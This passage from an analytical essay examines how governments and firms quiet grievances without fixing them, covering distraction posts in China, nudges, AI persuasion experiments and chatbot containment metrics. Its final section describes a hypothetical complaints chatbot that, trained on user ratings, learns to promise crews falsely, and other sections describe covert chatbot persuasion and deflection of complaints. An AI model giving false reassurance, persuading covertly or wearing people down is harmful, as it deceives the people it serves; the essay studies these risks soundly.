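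Xu thinks rulers seldom rely on targeted favours. The cost rises with each recipient, committed opponents are expensive to satisfy, and people left out resent it. Neither side can trust the other, since the government can stop paying once the danger passes and the recipient can take the money and protest later. Predictive software could shorten the list of people to pay, and surveillance could show when a recipient had gone back to organising, but neither would make the government's promises more reliable or the people left out less resentful. Xu acknowledges he cannot rule out that surveillance already guides individual benefits in China.

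### What governments automate now

Surveillance and risk scoring are well documented. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in Xinjiang that uses biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to control the Uyghur population. It also reports that incidents of public dissent in China have kept rising, which it attributes partly to unpaid wages, demolished homes and polluted water, problems that surveillance does not fix. The paper's examples concern monitoring and repression, not the automatic award of benefits.

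People still do much of the work of calming likely protesters. According to Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes*, neighbourhood agents in China must visit "key populations", settle complaints and prevent collective action, and they lose points and pay if they fail. *RATTY RATS SPY ON LESSER RATS* (2025), a blog's copy of a press report, describes a Communist Party department meant to keep personal problems from becoming threats to public order. It arranged counselling, more time to repay debts and other benefits for one man. A blog copy is weak evidence, but the method resembles what Pan found a decade earlier.

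A system that predicted who was about to organise a protest and offered that person a job or a debt extension would combine these existing parts. None of these accounts establishes that a government runs such a system. One would be easy to hide, because each favour could look like ordinary help. Convincing evidence would be a record showing that a risk score had changed somebody's benefits, or a comparison showing that people with high scores got more help than others in equal need.

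### Fifty organisers and 10,000 residents

In the hypothetical city where 10,000 people have unsafe water, replacing all the bad pipes would cost 20 million at the earlier prices. Fifty people organise the complaints. For 20,000 each, the city could fit filters in their homes and pay them to sit on a water panel, which would cost 1 million in total.

The city first has to find them. Suppose software produces a list that includes all 50, and that q is the share of people on the list who really are organisers. If the city gives everyone on the list the same offer, the cost is

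50 × 20,000 / q = 1,000,000 / q

If one person in four on the list is an organiser, the city pays 200 people and spends 4 million. The favours cost less than the pipes as long as q is above 5 per cent, so the software doesn't have to be very accurate. Its mistakes would also attract less attention than wrongful arrests, since someone who gets a free filter by mistake has little reason to complain.

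Now suppose the city identifies the organisers perfectly. They had been helping residents file 400 of the 540 complaints recorded each month. When they stop and nobody replaces them, the count falls to 140. When the ministry interviews the panel, all 50 members truthfully say their water is now clean.

If each of the 10,000 people has a separate tap, 9,950 taps are still unsafe. A test of 200 taps chosen at random would find about 199 unsafe, compared with about 100 if the city had replaced half the pipes.

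## Distraction, persuasion and nudging in place of policy change

Buying off fifty organisers still leaves 9,950 people with unsafe water, and the city may want to influence them too. It could flood local social media with posts about its football team, so that people talk less about the water. It could send every household a leaflet on boiling water, which might lead residents to see clean water as their own responsibility. Or it could put a chatbot on its website to argue that new pipes aren't worth the extra tax. All of these would probably cost far less than the pipes.

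### Changing the subject on Chinese social media

Some of the best evidence on government distraction comes from emails that an anonymous blogger released in December 2014. They were from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted from the emails 43,757 social media posts that government staff had written to look like the opinions of ordinary people. Such writers are known in China as the "50 cent party" because of a rumour that they earn that much for each post, but King and colleagues found no sign of such payments. More than 99 per cent of the posts came from government offices, including the tax and sports bureaus, whose staff reported them to the propaganda office as completed work.

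About 80 per cent of the leaked posts were cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs. Almost none argued with anyone, though journalists and most scholars had assumed that the writers argued with the government's critics. Staff might have reported only their most cheerful work, so the researchers also downloaded everything that 498 of the leaked accounts had posted on Weibo, a microblogging site. Cheerleading made up a smaller share of those posts, 51 per cent, but argument was still rare, at 6 per cent.

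The posts came in bursts, often around events that could bring crowds onto the streets. After riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office circulated an email about the violence at 5.30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it was telling the city it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues infer that the government wanted to draw attention away from possible protests. Their earlier research had found that Chinese censors remove posts that could lead to collective action but leave much criticism alone, which helps the central government judge local leaders.

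If they are right, the posts can work even when people notice a wrong. A farmer may still be angry about his land, and even say so online, but the posts have succeeded if he doesn't hear that other farmers are gathering outside the county office.

The often-quoted estimate of 448 million fabricated posts a year is an extrapolation from this one district. King and colleagues estimated that Zhanggong produced 154,216 posts in 2013, or 0.531 for each internet user. Applying that rate to Jiangxi gave 10.65 million posts. They then divided this by 14.68 million internet users in the province to get 0.7255 posts per user, and applied that to the whole country:

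0.7255 × 617.58 million = 448 million

But the previous step had implied about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi. Applying Zhanggong's own rate directly to the country gives a lower figure:

0.531 × 617.58 million = 328 million

Both figures are enormous, and both assume that Zhanggong is typical, although its revolutionary history may make it unusual.

King and colleagues did not measure whether the posts distracted anyone. They estimate that the government fabricated about one in every 178 posts on commercial sites, so most users could easily have scrolled past them. But a burst of several hundred posts in a few hours might have dominated a local forum.

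### Reassurance without protection

Distraction is unlikely to work for long on people whose every bill reminds them of the problem. A government can instead offer symbolic reassurance by acknowledging the problem and appearing to deal with it. In *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (1973), the political scientist Murray Edelman points out that Americans would protest if private electricity companies raised their prices whenever they liked, but accept the same increases when a public commission has approved them, because they believe the commission is protecting them. Economists had found that such commissions typically did little to keep prices low.

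*Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), an earlier article by Edelman, distinguishes people's interest in resources, such as a lower bill, from their interest in symbols that suggest a threat is under control. People may go quiet because they got either one, because they don't care, or because they have given up. If complaints stopped after a city set up a water commission, an auditor would have to find out which of these was the reason.

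The officials may be sincere. Edelman thinks the people who spread the most powerful political symbols believe in them. He expects symbols to work best when people are anxious and can't easily tell what a policy does, and to work poorly on people who can see the results for themselves. Black residents of American cities, he writes, typically judged progress towards equality by their own daily lives, not by news of civil rights laws. A water commission might reassure people whose contaminated water looks clean, but not people whose tap water is brown. It might also reassure residents of other districts who could otherwise have supported the people with brown water.

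Symbols can also help bring about real change. Tallent, Jan and Sattelmayer (2026) found in *More than Symbols* that symbolic policies can broaden support for ambitious climate measures when politicians combine the two. For instance, a mayor who gave up an official car might find it easier to raise fuel taxes. The gesture would be a substitute for policy only if the tax increase never followed.

Some autocrats use reassurance to defend their whole record in office. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, argue that many recent rulers stay in power by convincing citizens that they are competent, whereas earlier dictators relied on terror. In their data on rulers of non-democracies who lasted at least five years, 62 per cent of those who took power in the 1980s had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 per cent of those who took power in the 2000s.

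One example comes from Lee Kuan Yew, the longtime leader of Singapore, who recalled how he had dealt with communist students occupying schools. He cut off the water and electricity, waited, and told parents that dysentery would spread. The sit-in ended without difficulty. This was much better than shooting the students, but it didn't address whatever had made them occupy the schools.

Fewer killings are a real improvement, but managed information may not be the main reason for the drop. Guriev and Treisman also mention pressure from the human rights movement and the decline of authoritarian ideologies. Rulers can return to open repression, as Turkey's government may have done after the 2016 coup attempt.

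*How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) presents an earlier mathematical model in which citizens can't observe a ruler's competence directly. They judge it from state propaganda, independent media and their own living standards. The ruler can pay for more propaganda, censor the media or buy off the educated elite, but this spending lowers citizens' living standards. An incompetent ruler can survive if economic shocks are not too large, and may gain a reputation for competence while people get poorer.

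Propaganda costs money that could go to public services, and citizens notice when services get worse. This limits how much propaganda a ruler can use, but the limit would weaken if persuasion became very cheap.

### Nudges that displace other policies

A nudge changes how people encounter a choice but leaves their options open. For example, an employer might enrol workers in a pension automatically but let them leave. The behavioural scientists Chater and Loewenstein had long supported this approach but came to think it was a mistake. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023), they distinguish policies that help individuals cope with a system (the "i-frame") from policies that change the system's rules (the "s-frame"). They argue that i-frame policies draw attention and support away from s-frame ones, and that companies promote i-frame policies to avoid taxes and regulation.

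They compare these companies to slum landlords who blame their tenants' illnesses on poor hand-washing. Well-meaning scientists might then encourage tenants to use soap and boil their water, which would probably help only a little. Meanwhile, there might be less pressure for laws requiring landlords to provide sanitation and safe drinking water.

Nudges seem to achieve less than their supporters once hoped. Chater and Loewenstein cite an analysis by DellaVigna and Linos of all 126 trials run by two large American nudge units, involving 23 million people. The average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges reported in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to the selective publication of striking results.

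Even a nudge that changes many people's choices may have little other effect. In a Swiss trial, more than 85 per cent of individuals whose supplier had switched them to a more expensive green electricity tariff stayed on it. Chater and Loewenstein object that such switching mostly reallocates existing green power among customers without producing more.

In 2017 Richard Thaler, an economist who helped to invent nudging, complained that critics who said nudges also displace better policies offered no evidence beyond a newspaper opinion piece. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* describes how his remark led the researchers who wrote it to run experiments.

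Loewenstein was one of those researchers. In their first experiment, some participants could choose only whether to introduce a carbon tax, and 70 per cent chose to. Others could also choose a nudge that would enrol households in a renewable energy plan by default. Only 55 per cent of this group chose the tax, either alone or with the nudge. In a later experiment, a nudge about retirement savings did not reduce support for the carbon tax, so people weren't just avoiding two policies at once. Among graduates of a public policy school, 76 per cent supported the tax if asked about it first, but only 59 per cent did if asked about the green nudge first.

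These were hypothetical choices in surveys, and the effect outside them may be smaller. Chater and Loewenstein cite a study in Japan in which households became less supportive of a carbon tax after researchers asked them to report their own efforts to save energy. But they also cite a review of many studies that found such effects on policy support were small.

Defenders of nudges can reply that a small effect is worthwhile if it costs almost nothing. An effect of 1.4 percentage points means that 14,000 more people in every million do what the nudge encourages, perhaps for the price of rewording a letter. Governments can also combine nudges with stronger measures, as they do when they both tax cigarettes and put warnings on the packets.

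The last experiment partly backs the defenders. When the researchers told participants how little the green nudge would reduce emissions, support for the tax rose from 60 to 72 per cent, and support for the nudge hardly changed. This suggests that nudges displace other policies largely because people overestimate what nudges will achieve. A city that sent out a leaflet on boiling water could therefore limit the damage by saying that boiling is a stopgap and giving a date for the repairs.

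### How much AI can change people's opinions

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can respond to each resident's objections. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI models that were trying to persuade them. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. The newest models in the study dated from early 2025, so current ones may well be more persuasive.

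The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale when told simply to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point.

More persuasive AI tended to be less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which nearly 30 per cent, or between six and seven, were false or misleading. An average conversation had about one. But the inaccuracy doesn't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate without becoming more persuasive. A government might therefore be able to persuade people honestly without being much less persuasive.

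These participants had agreed to talk to a persuasive chatbot, which most people never do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a general-purpose assistant, paid Americans to use it for four weeks to get used to it, and then divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against the user's existing view of universal basic income, but only when there was a natural opening in the conversation. Universal basic income is a regular payment from the government to everyone. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and at the end one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

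Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by about 21.

After five weeks, only a third of the covert assistant's users had encountered a mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40 per cent of users still never saw a mention. Lack of exposure explains only part of the result. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who encountered the argument was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users who had more of the covert conversations weren't persuaded more. The covert conversations had a median of 54 words about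 basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

The experiment probably shows roughly what a cautious company could achieve by changing a chatbot's instructions. A company that trained its model specifically to persuade might do better. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one by generating at least a dozen replies at each turn and sending the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive.

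### Changing minds and changing behaviour

A government judged on complaints might care more about what people do than about what they believe. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In two experiments with 14,779 people, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with conversations on neutral topics.

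The methods that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, the researchers could have missed a modest relationship. But other results suggest that changing minds and prompting action are different tasks. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, yet it produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

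If discouragement works in a similar way, a chatbot could stop people from complaining without changing their minds about the water. Complaints would fall, but an opinion survey would show as much discontent as before.

Neither the petition experiments nor the work on basic income tested whether people can be talked out of acting on a grievance. The petition experiments encouraged people to act, and talking someone out of a protest may be easier or harder than talking them into signing something. A direct test would recruit people who already planned to file a complaint, give a random half a conversation designed to put them off, and count how many in each half went ahead. The researchers would then have to tell all the participants about the experiment and help them file.

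### A captive audience

A government service could avoid much of the exposure problem. Someone who contacts the water office about brown tap water has already raised the subject, so the office, unlike the covert assistant, doesn't need to wait for an opening. That person may also have to get past the office's chatbot to report the problem.

The experiment on basic income suggests how much this would matter. If everyone had encountered the assistant's passing remarks and reacted like the people who did, the overall effect would have been about 0.068 instead of 0.034. Getting close to 0.36 would probably take a sustained argument, which users would recognise. Participants rated the openly persuasive conversation as much more biased than a neutral one.

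Even when an assistant slipped in arguments covertly, its users were slightly more likely to think that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. This gives a company a reason to hold back, because its customers can go elsewhere. But residents can't take a complaint about their pipes to another city's water office. They may be able to vote against the mayor, but that's a slow and uncertain response to a biased chatbot.

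People with a grievance, however, may be harder to persuade than the participants in these studies. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it. Someone who fills buckets at five every morning knows a lot about the water supply, and Edelman's argument suggests that such people would trust their own experience. A chatbot could probably persuade them more easily on questions they can't check, such as whether the landlord's tank is to blame or whether complaining will do any good. It also can't reach residents who never contact the office, although their views may matter in an election.

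### Telling legitimate persuasion from pacification

Governments have to persuade people. A health department that never argued for vaccination would be failing at its job, and a city may have good reasons to spend money on a clinic before it replaces the pipes. An auditor can ask whether any given campaign is truthful, open, and compatible with changing the policy.

To be truthful, a message must leave an accurate overall impression as well as make accurate statements. Every tribute to a revolutionary martyr might be accurate and still contribute to a misleading impression, and a chatbot could mislead people by giving 22 correct facts about the cost of pipes while leaving out the cost of the illnesses. Openness means that people know who is speaking and that the speaker is trying to persuade them. Staff of the Zhanggong tax bureau would not have been open even if everything they posted had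 been true.

Persuasion is compatible with changing the policy if residents who remain unconvinced can still get their case considered by someone with the power to act on it. A chatbot that argues repairs are too expensive meets this condition if it files the complaint anyway, but not if residents have to accept the argument or give up before the conversation will end. The person who receives the complaint must also be able to approve repairs, or filing it is only another form of symbolic reassurance.

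| What the city does | True? | Open? | Compatible with changing the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pose as residents and post about football whenever people discuss a protest | Perhaps | No | No, if the posts bury the discussion |
| A leaflet explains how to boil water and gives the date of the repairs | Yes, if the city keeps to the date | Yes | Yes |
| A leaflet presents boiling as the solution | No | Yes | No |
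| A labelled chatbot explains the cost of new pipes, links to the accounts and files the complaint | Yes, if the accounts are right | Yes | Yes, if an official with a budget reviews it |
| The chatbot slips the same argument into answers about rubbish collection | Perhaps | No | Doubtful |

An auditor can check for most of these tactics from outside. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot's covert persuasion has to appear in what it writes, so auditors could send it the same questions every month and look for changes. Fabricated posts are harder to detect, and King and colleagues needed a leak to identify them. Nudges and symbolic policies are public, so an auditor can compare what the city led people to expect from them with what they achieved.

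Even persuasion that passes all three tests doesn't redress a grievance. Residents may accept an honest case against new pipes and withdraw their complaints, but their water is still unsafe.

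## Automated customer service and the abandoned complaint

A chatbot can reduce complaints without persuading anyone. If it is slow or unhelpful enough, people give up before their complaint reaches someone who could act on it, just as callers sometimes hang up on a phone company's menu. This can happen without companies intending it, because they may judge automated service by figures that count an abandoned complaint as a success.

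### When giving up counts as a success

A deflection rate is the share of questions and complaints that never reach a human agent because the customer used a chatbot, a help page or another form of self-service. A containment rate is narrower, covering the share of sessions in one chatbot or phone menu that end there without a transfer to a person, according to Resolve247, a software vendor.

Calabrio's *Demystifying chatbot containment rates with analytics* adds that the customer's problem must have been solved. But software can record a transfer much more easily than it can tell whether a problem has been solved. Decagon, which sells AI customer service, warns that looser definitions count every session in which nobody asked for a person as contained, including those that customers abandoned in frustration.

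Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company's chatbot about a wrong charge, and the company owes each of them a refund. The chatbot refunds 400 and transfers 300 to staff. The other 300 get worn out and leave without a refund. The dashboard shows that 70 per cent of the conversations were "contained", meaning they were not transferred to staff. It would show the same figure if the chatbot had refunded all 700.

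The 300 who gave up can show up in other records. Suppose 150 of them contact the company again within 30 days, including 50 within the first day, and another 60 close their accounts without saying why.

| What the company checks | Customers it no longer counts as contained | Containment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers only | 0 | 70% |
| Re-contact within 24 hours | 50 | 65% |
| Re-contact within 30 days | 150 | 55% |
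| Re-contact within 30 days and account closures | 210 | 49% |
| Refunds granted | 300 | 40% |

The last 90 people neither came back nor closed their accounts, so the company can find them only through its refund records. In practice, many problems don't call for a refund. Some customers also close their accounts for unrelated reasons, so the company would have to compare closures with the usual rate. A city water office can't use closures, because its customers have no other supplier.

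Even vendors disagree about how to calculate deflection. Voiceflow points out that, for the same traffic, one formula gives a score of 4 and another gives 80 per cent. It advises buyers to ask whether an abandoned session counts, and says most product demonstrations fail this test. Pursuing a high rate can also discourage good service. A chatbot that quickly passes a complicated dispute to the right person has served the customer well, but the transfer lowers its containment rate.

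### Hassle as a way to screen claims

Companies could use hassle to limit refunds long before they had chatbots. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) models a company whose first-level agents can offer only limited compensation. A customer who wants more has to spend extra time and effort going to a manager. In one call centre described in *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), agents could send a replacement or look up an order, but told anyone who insisted on a refund to call the US headquarters during business hours.

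In a simplified version of the model, a customer takes the claim to a manager if

p × (R − a) > h

Here R is the full refund, a is what the first agent offers, p is the chance that the manager grants the refund, and h is how much the customer would pay to avoid the hassle. Suppose the first agent offers 15, managers always grant valid claims, and h is 20. A customer with a valid claim for 60 would gain 45 by going to the manager, and so does. A customer with a valid claim for 30 would gain only 15, and so gives up. Someone who has invented a claim for 60 and has a 30 per cent chance of fooling the manager would expect to gain 13.50, and also gives up.

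Hassle can therefore deter fraud, which gives companies a legitimate reason to use it. But it also deters people with small valid claims, and whether someone gives up depends on the person as well as the claim. Someone who can't make calls at work might put the hassle at 50 and abandon a valid claim for 60, while a retired neighbour who puts it at 10 pursues a claim for 30. *Why is customer service so bad?* mentions surveys suggesting that women, African Americans and Latinos may face higher hassle costs than other customers.

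The model explains why a company might profit from frustrating people, but it doesn't estimate how many companies frustrate people deliberately. Zhu said he and Dukes relied on anecdotes and published reports instead of measuring customer service across industries, according to the Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'*.

Behavioural scientists call this kind of needless friction "sludge" when it keeps people from something they want or have a right to. Researchers who study public services use the broader term "administrative burden" for the difficulties people face in dealing with a bureaucracy. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes three types of burden. A resident with brown tap water faces learning costs in finding out which office is responsible, compliance costs in filling in its form, and psychological costs in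 explaining the problem again to every new clerk.

Some of this burden is unavoidable, since a repair crew needs an address. But Schmitz and colleagues cite research finding that some governments knowingly tolerate, or even maintain, burdens that stop people from claiming what they are entitled to. Governments may also come to depend on these burdens. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on the share of eligible people who have claimed in the past.

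### From doom loops to better chatbots

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau looked into banks' chatbots in 2023, when all ten of the country's largest commercial banks used them. Its report *Chatbots in consumer finance* describes customers stuck in "doom loops" of unhelpful replies with no way to reach a person. One had received a notice for a debt they said they didn't owe, and the chat kept telling them to log in to an account they didn't have. Another customer's bank promised over chat to open a dispute and provide a credit within 48 hours. A week later, an agent confirmed that nobody had opened the dispute.

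These complaints show what can go wrong but not how often. Many of the chatbots relied on menus and keywords, and today's models interpret customers' messages far better. But a chatbot that interprets a complaint correctly still needs permission to refund anything. The CFPB suggested that some companies might choose automation partly because it is less likely than a person to waive a fee.

A randomized experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, provides better evidence about what happens when AI takes over customer service. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed 647 workers in August 2024. Of these, 302 supervised an AI system that handled standard problems, and dealt with everything else themselves. The others handled all their chats themselves.

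The AI system made chats shorter and had little effect on how many customers returned with the same problem within seven days, but customers rated its chats much lower. A manager who looked only at speed and re-contact would have called it a success. The low ratings could partly reflect a dislike of talking to software, and customers rated only 17 per cent of all chats. Staff handled the great majority of chats in the experiment, and 43 per cent of all chats led to another contact, so a company can't blame the chatbot for repeat contacts without knowing how often customers return after talking to staff.

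When the AI system handed over a problem it couldn't solve, workers kept up the quality of service. They did worse when it handed over customers who were already frustrated, sending fewer messages and looking less actively for solutions. Wang and colleagues found that stepping in earlier helped. A company that made customers ask for a person three times before transferring them might therefore raise its containment rate but make the remaining transfers less useful.

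Workers who had AI help with some chats also gave more attention to their other customers. Automation can answer at night and costs less. The CFPB cites an estimate that it saved banks about $0.70 per interaction. An AI system with authority to grant refunds could also remove the hassle in Dukes and Zhu's model, because customers with valid claims would no longer need to find a manager.

### What Social Security's waiting times left out

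The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, greatly expanded its automated phone service in the year to September 2025. The agency served 68 million callers, 65 per cent more than the year before, and its reported average wait fell from 30 minutes in January to 7 in September. An audit by its inspector general, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), found that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved.

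They were accurate under the agency's definitions, which counted a caller who accepted the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. Suppose one caller holds for 21 minutes and two others each wait an hour for a callback. The reported average is

(21 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 7 minutes

although the three people waited 47 minutes on average. The real figures for September were similar. People who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes on average, and people who chose a callback waited about an hour. The averages also left out some 25 million calls over the year that ended without service, including callbacks that staff hadn't made by the end of the day and then cancelled.

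The rise in callers served came from automation, which handled about 300,000 calls a month in the earlier year and almost 2.9 million a month in the later one. That is about 31 million more calls a year, but the total number of callers served rose by only about 27 million, so employees must have served roughly 4 million fewer. This is a rough estimate, because the earlier figures came from a different phone system and the auditors did not check them.

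Many of those automated calls probably gave people what they needed, such as the status of a claim. The agency deserves some credit for counting calls as abandoned when callers hung up without responding to the menu. But it may well have counted callers as served when they heard an answer to the wrong question and then hung up.

In the agency's post-call survey, 87 per cent of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. But callers who dealt only with the automated service never got the survey, so it couldn't show whether their issues were resolved. Beijing's complaint hotline at least phones a random sample of complainants.

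In July 2025 the agency removed most of its phone measures, including callback waits, from its public website. Its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers that it had changed its measures to avoid discouraging people from calling, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). A long published wait could put people off, but the agency could have shown callers the current wait and still published past averages for anyone judging its service.

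### A right to reach a person

Spain has passed a law that limits automated service and the ways companies can measure it. The law covers large companies, providers of basic services such as water and electricity, and the central government. They have until 28 December 2026 to comply (Salvador, 2026, *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención*).

Under the text in the official gazette (BOE, 2025), companies may not rely on automated service alone, and customers can ask for a person at any point in a call or chat. The target for answering these requests is less clear. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm, summarizes it as three minutes "on average", in at least 95 per cent of cases. If nine callers wait one minute and one waits 20, the average is 2.9 minutes, but only 90 per cent got through within three. Regulators will have to decide which calculation to use.

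Other provisions deal directly with abandoned complaints. A company can't count a call as properly answered unless the caller was able to explain the problem and ask for a person. It can't close a complaint just because its own deadline has passed, or survey customers about their satisfaction before resolving their problem. It must also hire an outside auditor to check its published service figures. Banks follow separate rules and are exempt from the provisions on surveys and audits, even though some of the best-known complaints about chatbots concern banks.

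The law doesn't require the person who answers to have the authority to grant a refund, so a company could comply by hiring more of the first-level agents in Dukes and Zhu's model. But a dissatisfied customer can ask for a supervisor during the same call, and if none is free within three minutes, the company can call back that working day. This should make pursuing a claim less of a hassle, provided the supervisor can approve a payment.

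### When AI agents do the complaining

AI can also make complaining easier. It can explain the rules, write the letter, keep track of deadlines and reply to a rejection. An agent that monitored published water tests might alert a household to a problem it hadn't noticed.

Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions in which officials or other credible sources attributed a surge in demand for a government service to AI. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025. Some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long. In 87 per cent of the 84 cases, AI had helped write legally sophisticated text, and in almost all of them people still handled the rest of the process.

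The collection doesn't show how much of any surge AI caused. It includes only services for which somebody had publicly blamed AI, and demand for some of them began rising before ChatGPT existed. But AI could plausibly increase demand, and simpler technology has had a similar effect. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33 per cent.

Cheaper complaining breaks the link between this year's complaint count and last year's. In the hypothetical city with unsafe water, a fifth of the people who blamed the city spoke up, and the office recorded 540 complaints. If AI agents raised that share to three fifths, the count would be

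10,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 1,620

with the water no worse than before. Even if the city had replaced half the bad pipes in the meantime, it would record 810. Comparing districts would also become harder, because one where many people used agents would look worse than an equally troubled one where few did.

The higher count would still be more informative in one respect, because the city would hear from people who had kept quiet. But it would also include more duplicates and false claims. In Brazil, some people have used AI to fake medical certificates for disability benefits.

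Making complaints easier to pursue also makes hassle a poor way to screen out invalid claims. If an agent cuts the cost of pursuing a claim from 20 to 1, a customer with a valid claim for 30 will go ahead, but so will someone with an invented claim for 60. The company then has to examine claims on their merits, pay more of them, or find obstacles that agents can't overcome.

Governments face the same choice. They added friction in 14 of the 84 cases and introduced their own AI tools in 21, for example to detect fake certificates. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect friction to work in most cases and to be the quickest response, but warn that it most burdens poorer and less digitally skilled people. An office judged on complaint numbers has another reason to add friction, because a fee could bring the count back down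 within weeks.

The alternatives take longer to build. Schmitz and colleagues recommend preparing vulnerable services, partly through digital identity systems that can limit how many claims each person files. For burst pipes, a city might not need to know who is complaining. It could let agents file any number of reports and group them by address, so that fifty messages about one pipe lead to a single repair job.

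## What AI systems learn when approval is the reward

Suppose the hypothetical city lets residents rate its complaints chatbot with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and the developer trains the chatbot on the ratings. A pipe has burst and no crew is free until Thursday. The chatbot tells some residents the truth, and 30 per cent of them give it a thumbs-up. It tells others that a crew is on its way, and 80 per cent of them give it a thumbs-up, because they rate the conversation before they find out that this is false. Nobody told the chatbot to lie, but training on these ratings makes it give false promises more often.

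In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The procedure doesn't distinguish between earning a reward by solving a problem and earning it by influencing the person who gives it. If the developer trains the program on its total reward over many conversations, it can also learn to accept a bad rating now for better ones later. For example, a program rated by city residents might annoy them today by telling them to expect less from the city, then get better ratings from them for the rest of the year.

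### Platforms that maximized attention

Social media companies trained software on people's reactions long before they had chatbots. Their ranking systems predict which posts or videos a user will click, share or watch, and show those first. The industry calls these reactions engagement.

Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, used public statements to reconstruct how two companies moved beyond optimizing for engagement. One of them, YouTube, had aimed for a billion hours of viewing a day. In 2016 its engineers found about 150 changes that each raised viewing time slightly, some by as little as 0.2 per cent. Even at 0.2 per cent each, 150 gains would compound to 35 per cent. But people who watched for longer weren't necessarily enjoying it, so from 2015 YouTube also asked users whether its recommendations satisfied them, and built their answers into its recommendation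 system.

Around the start of 2018, Facebook told its product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions", which it measured by surveying users. Changes to its video recommendations cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day. Both companies accepted some loss of engagement, but neither published an evaluation of whether users were better off. Three years later, the leaked Facebook Files showed that social media still harmed users' wellbeing in many ways, according to *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing*.

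What people click on can differ from what they say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared two lists of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One list contained the top ten tweets from Twitter's engagement ranking, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users rated the political tweets in the engagement ranking lower and said those tweets made them angrier. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking kept people on the site longer.

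The researchers then made a list of the tweets each user most wanted to see. Each list was less angry and less partisan, but less partisan almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents was about as common as before. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so they may have underestimated what a real platform could do. But a city news feed ranked by satisfaction might similarly please people who have good water by never showing them complaints from people who don't.

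Newer experiments suggest that platforms can rank posts differently without losing their users. On the social network Bluesky, engagement ranking amplified contentious posts around the 2024 US election, while two alternatives gave people a positive experience, according to Northwestern University (2026). *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month experiment with 9,386 users, which used a browser extension to change what people saw on X, Facebook and Reddit. On average, the five alternative rankings it tested narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time spent rose slightly on X and fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing.

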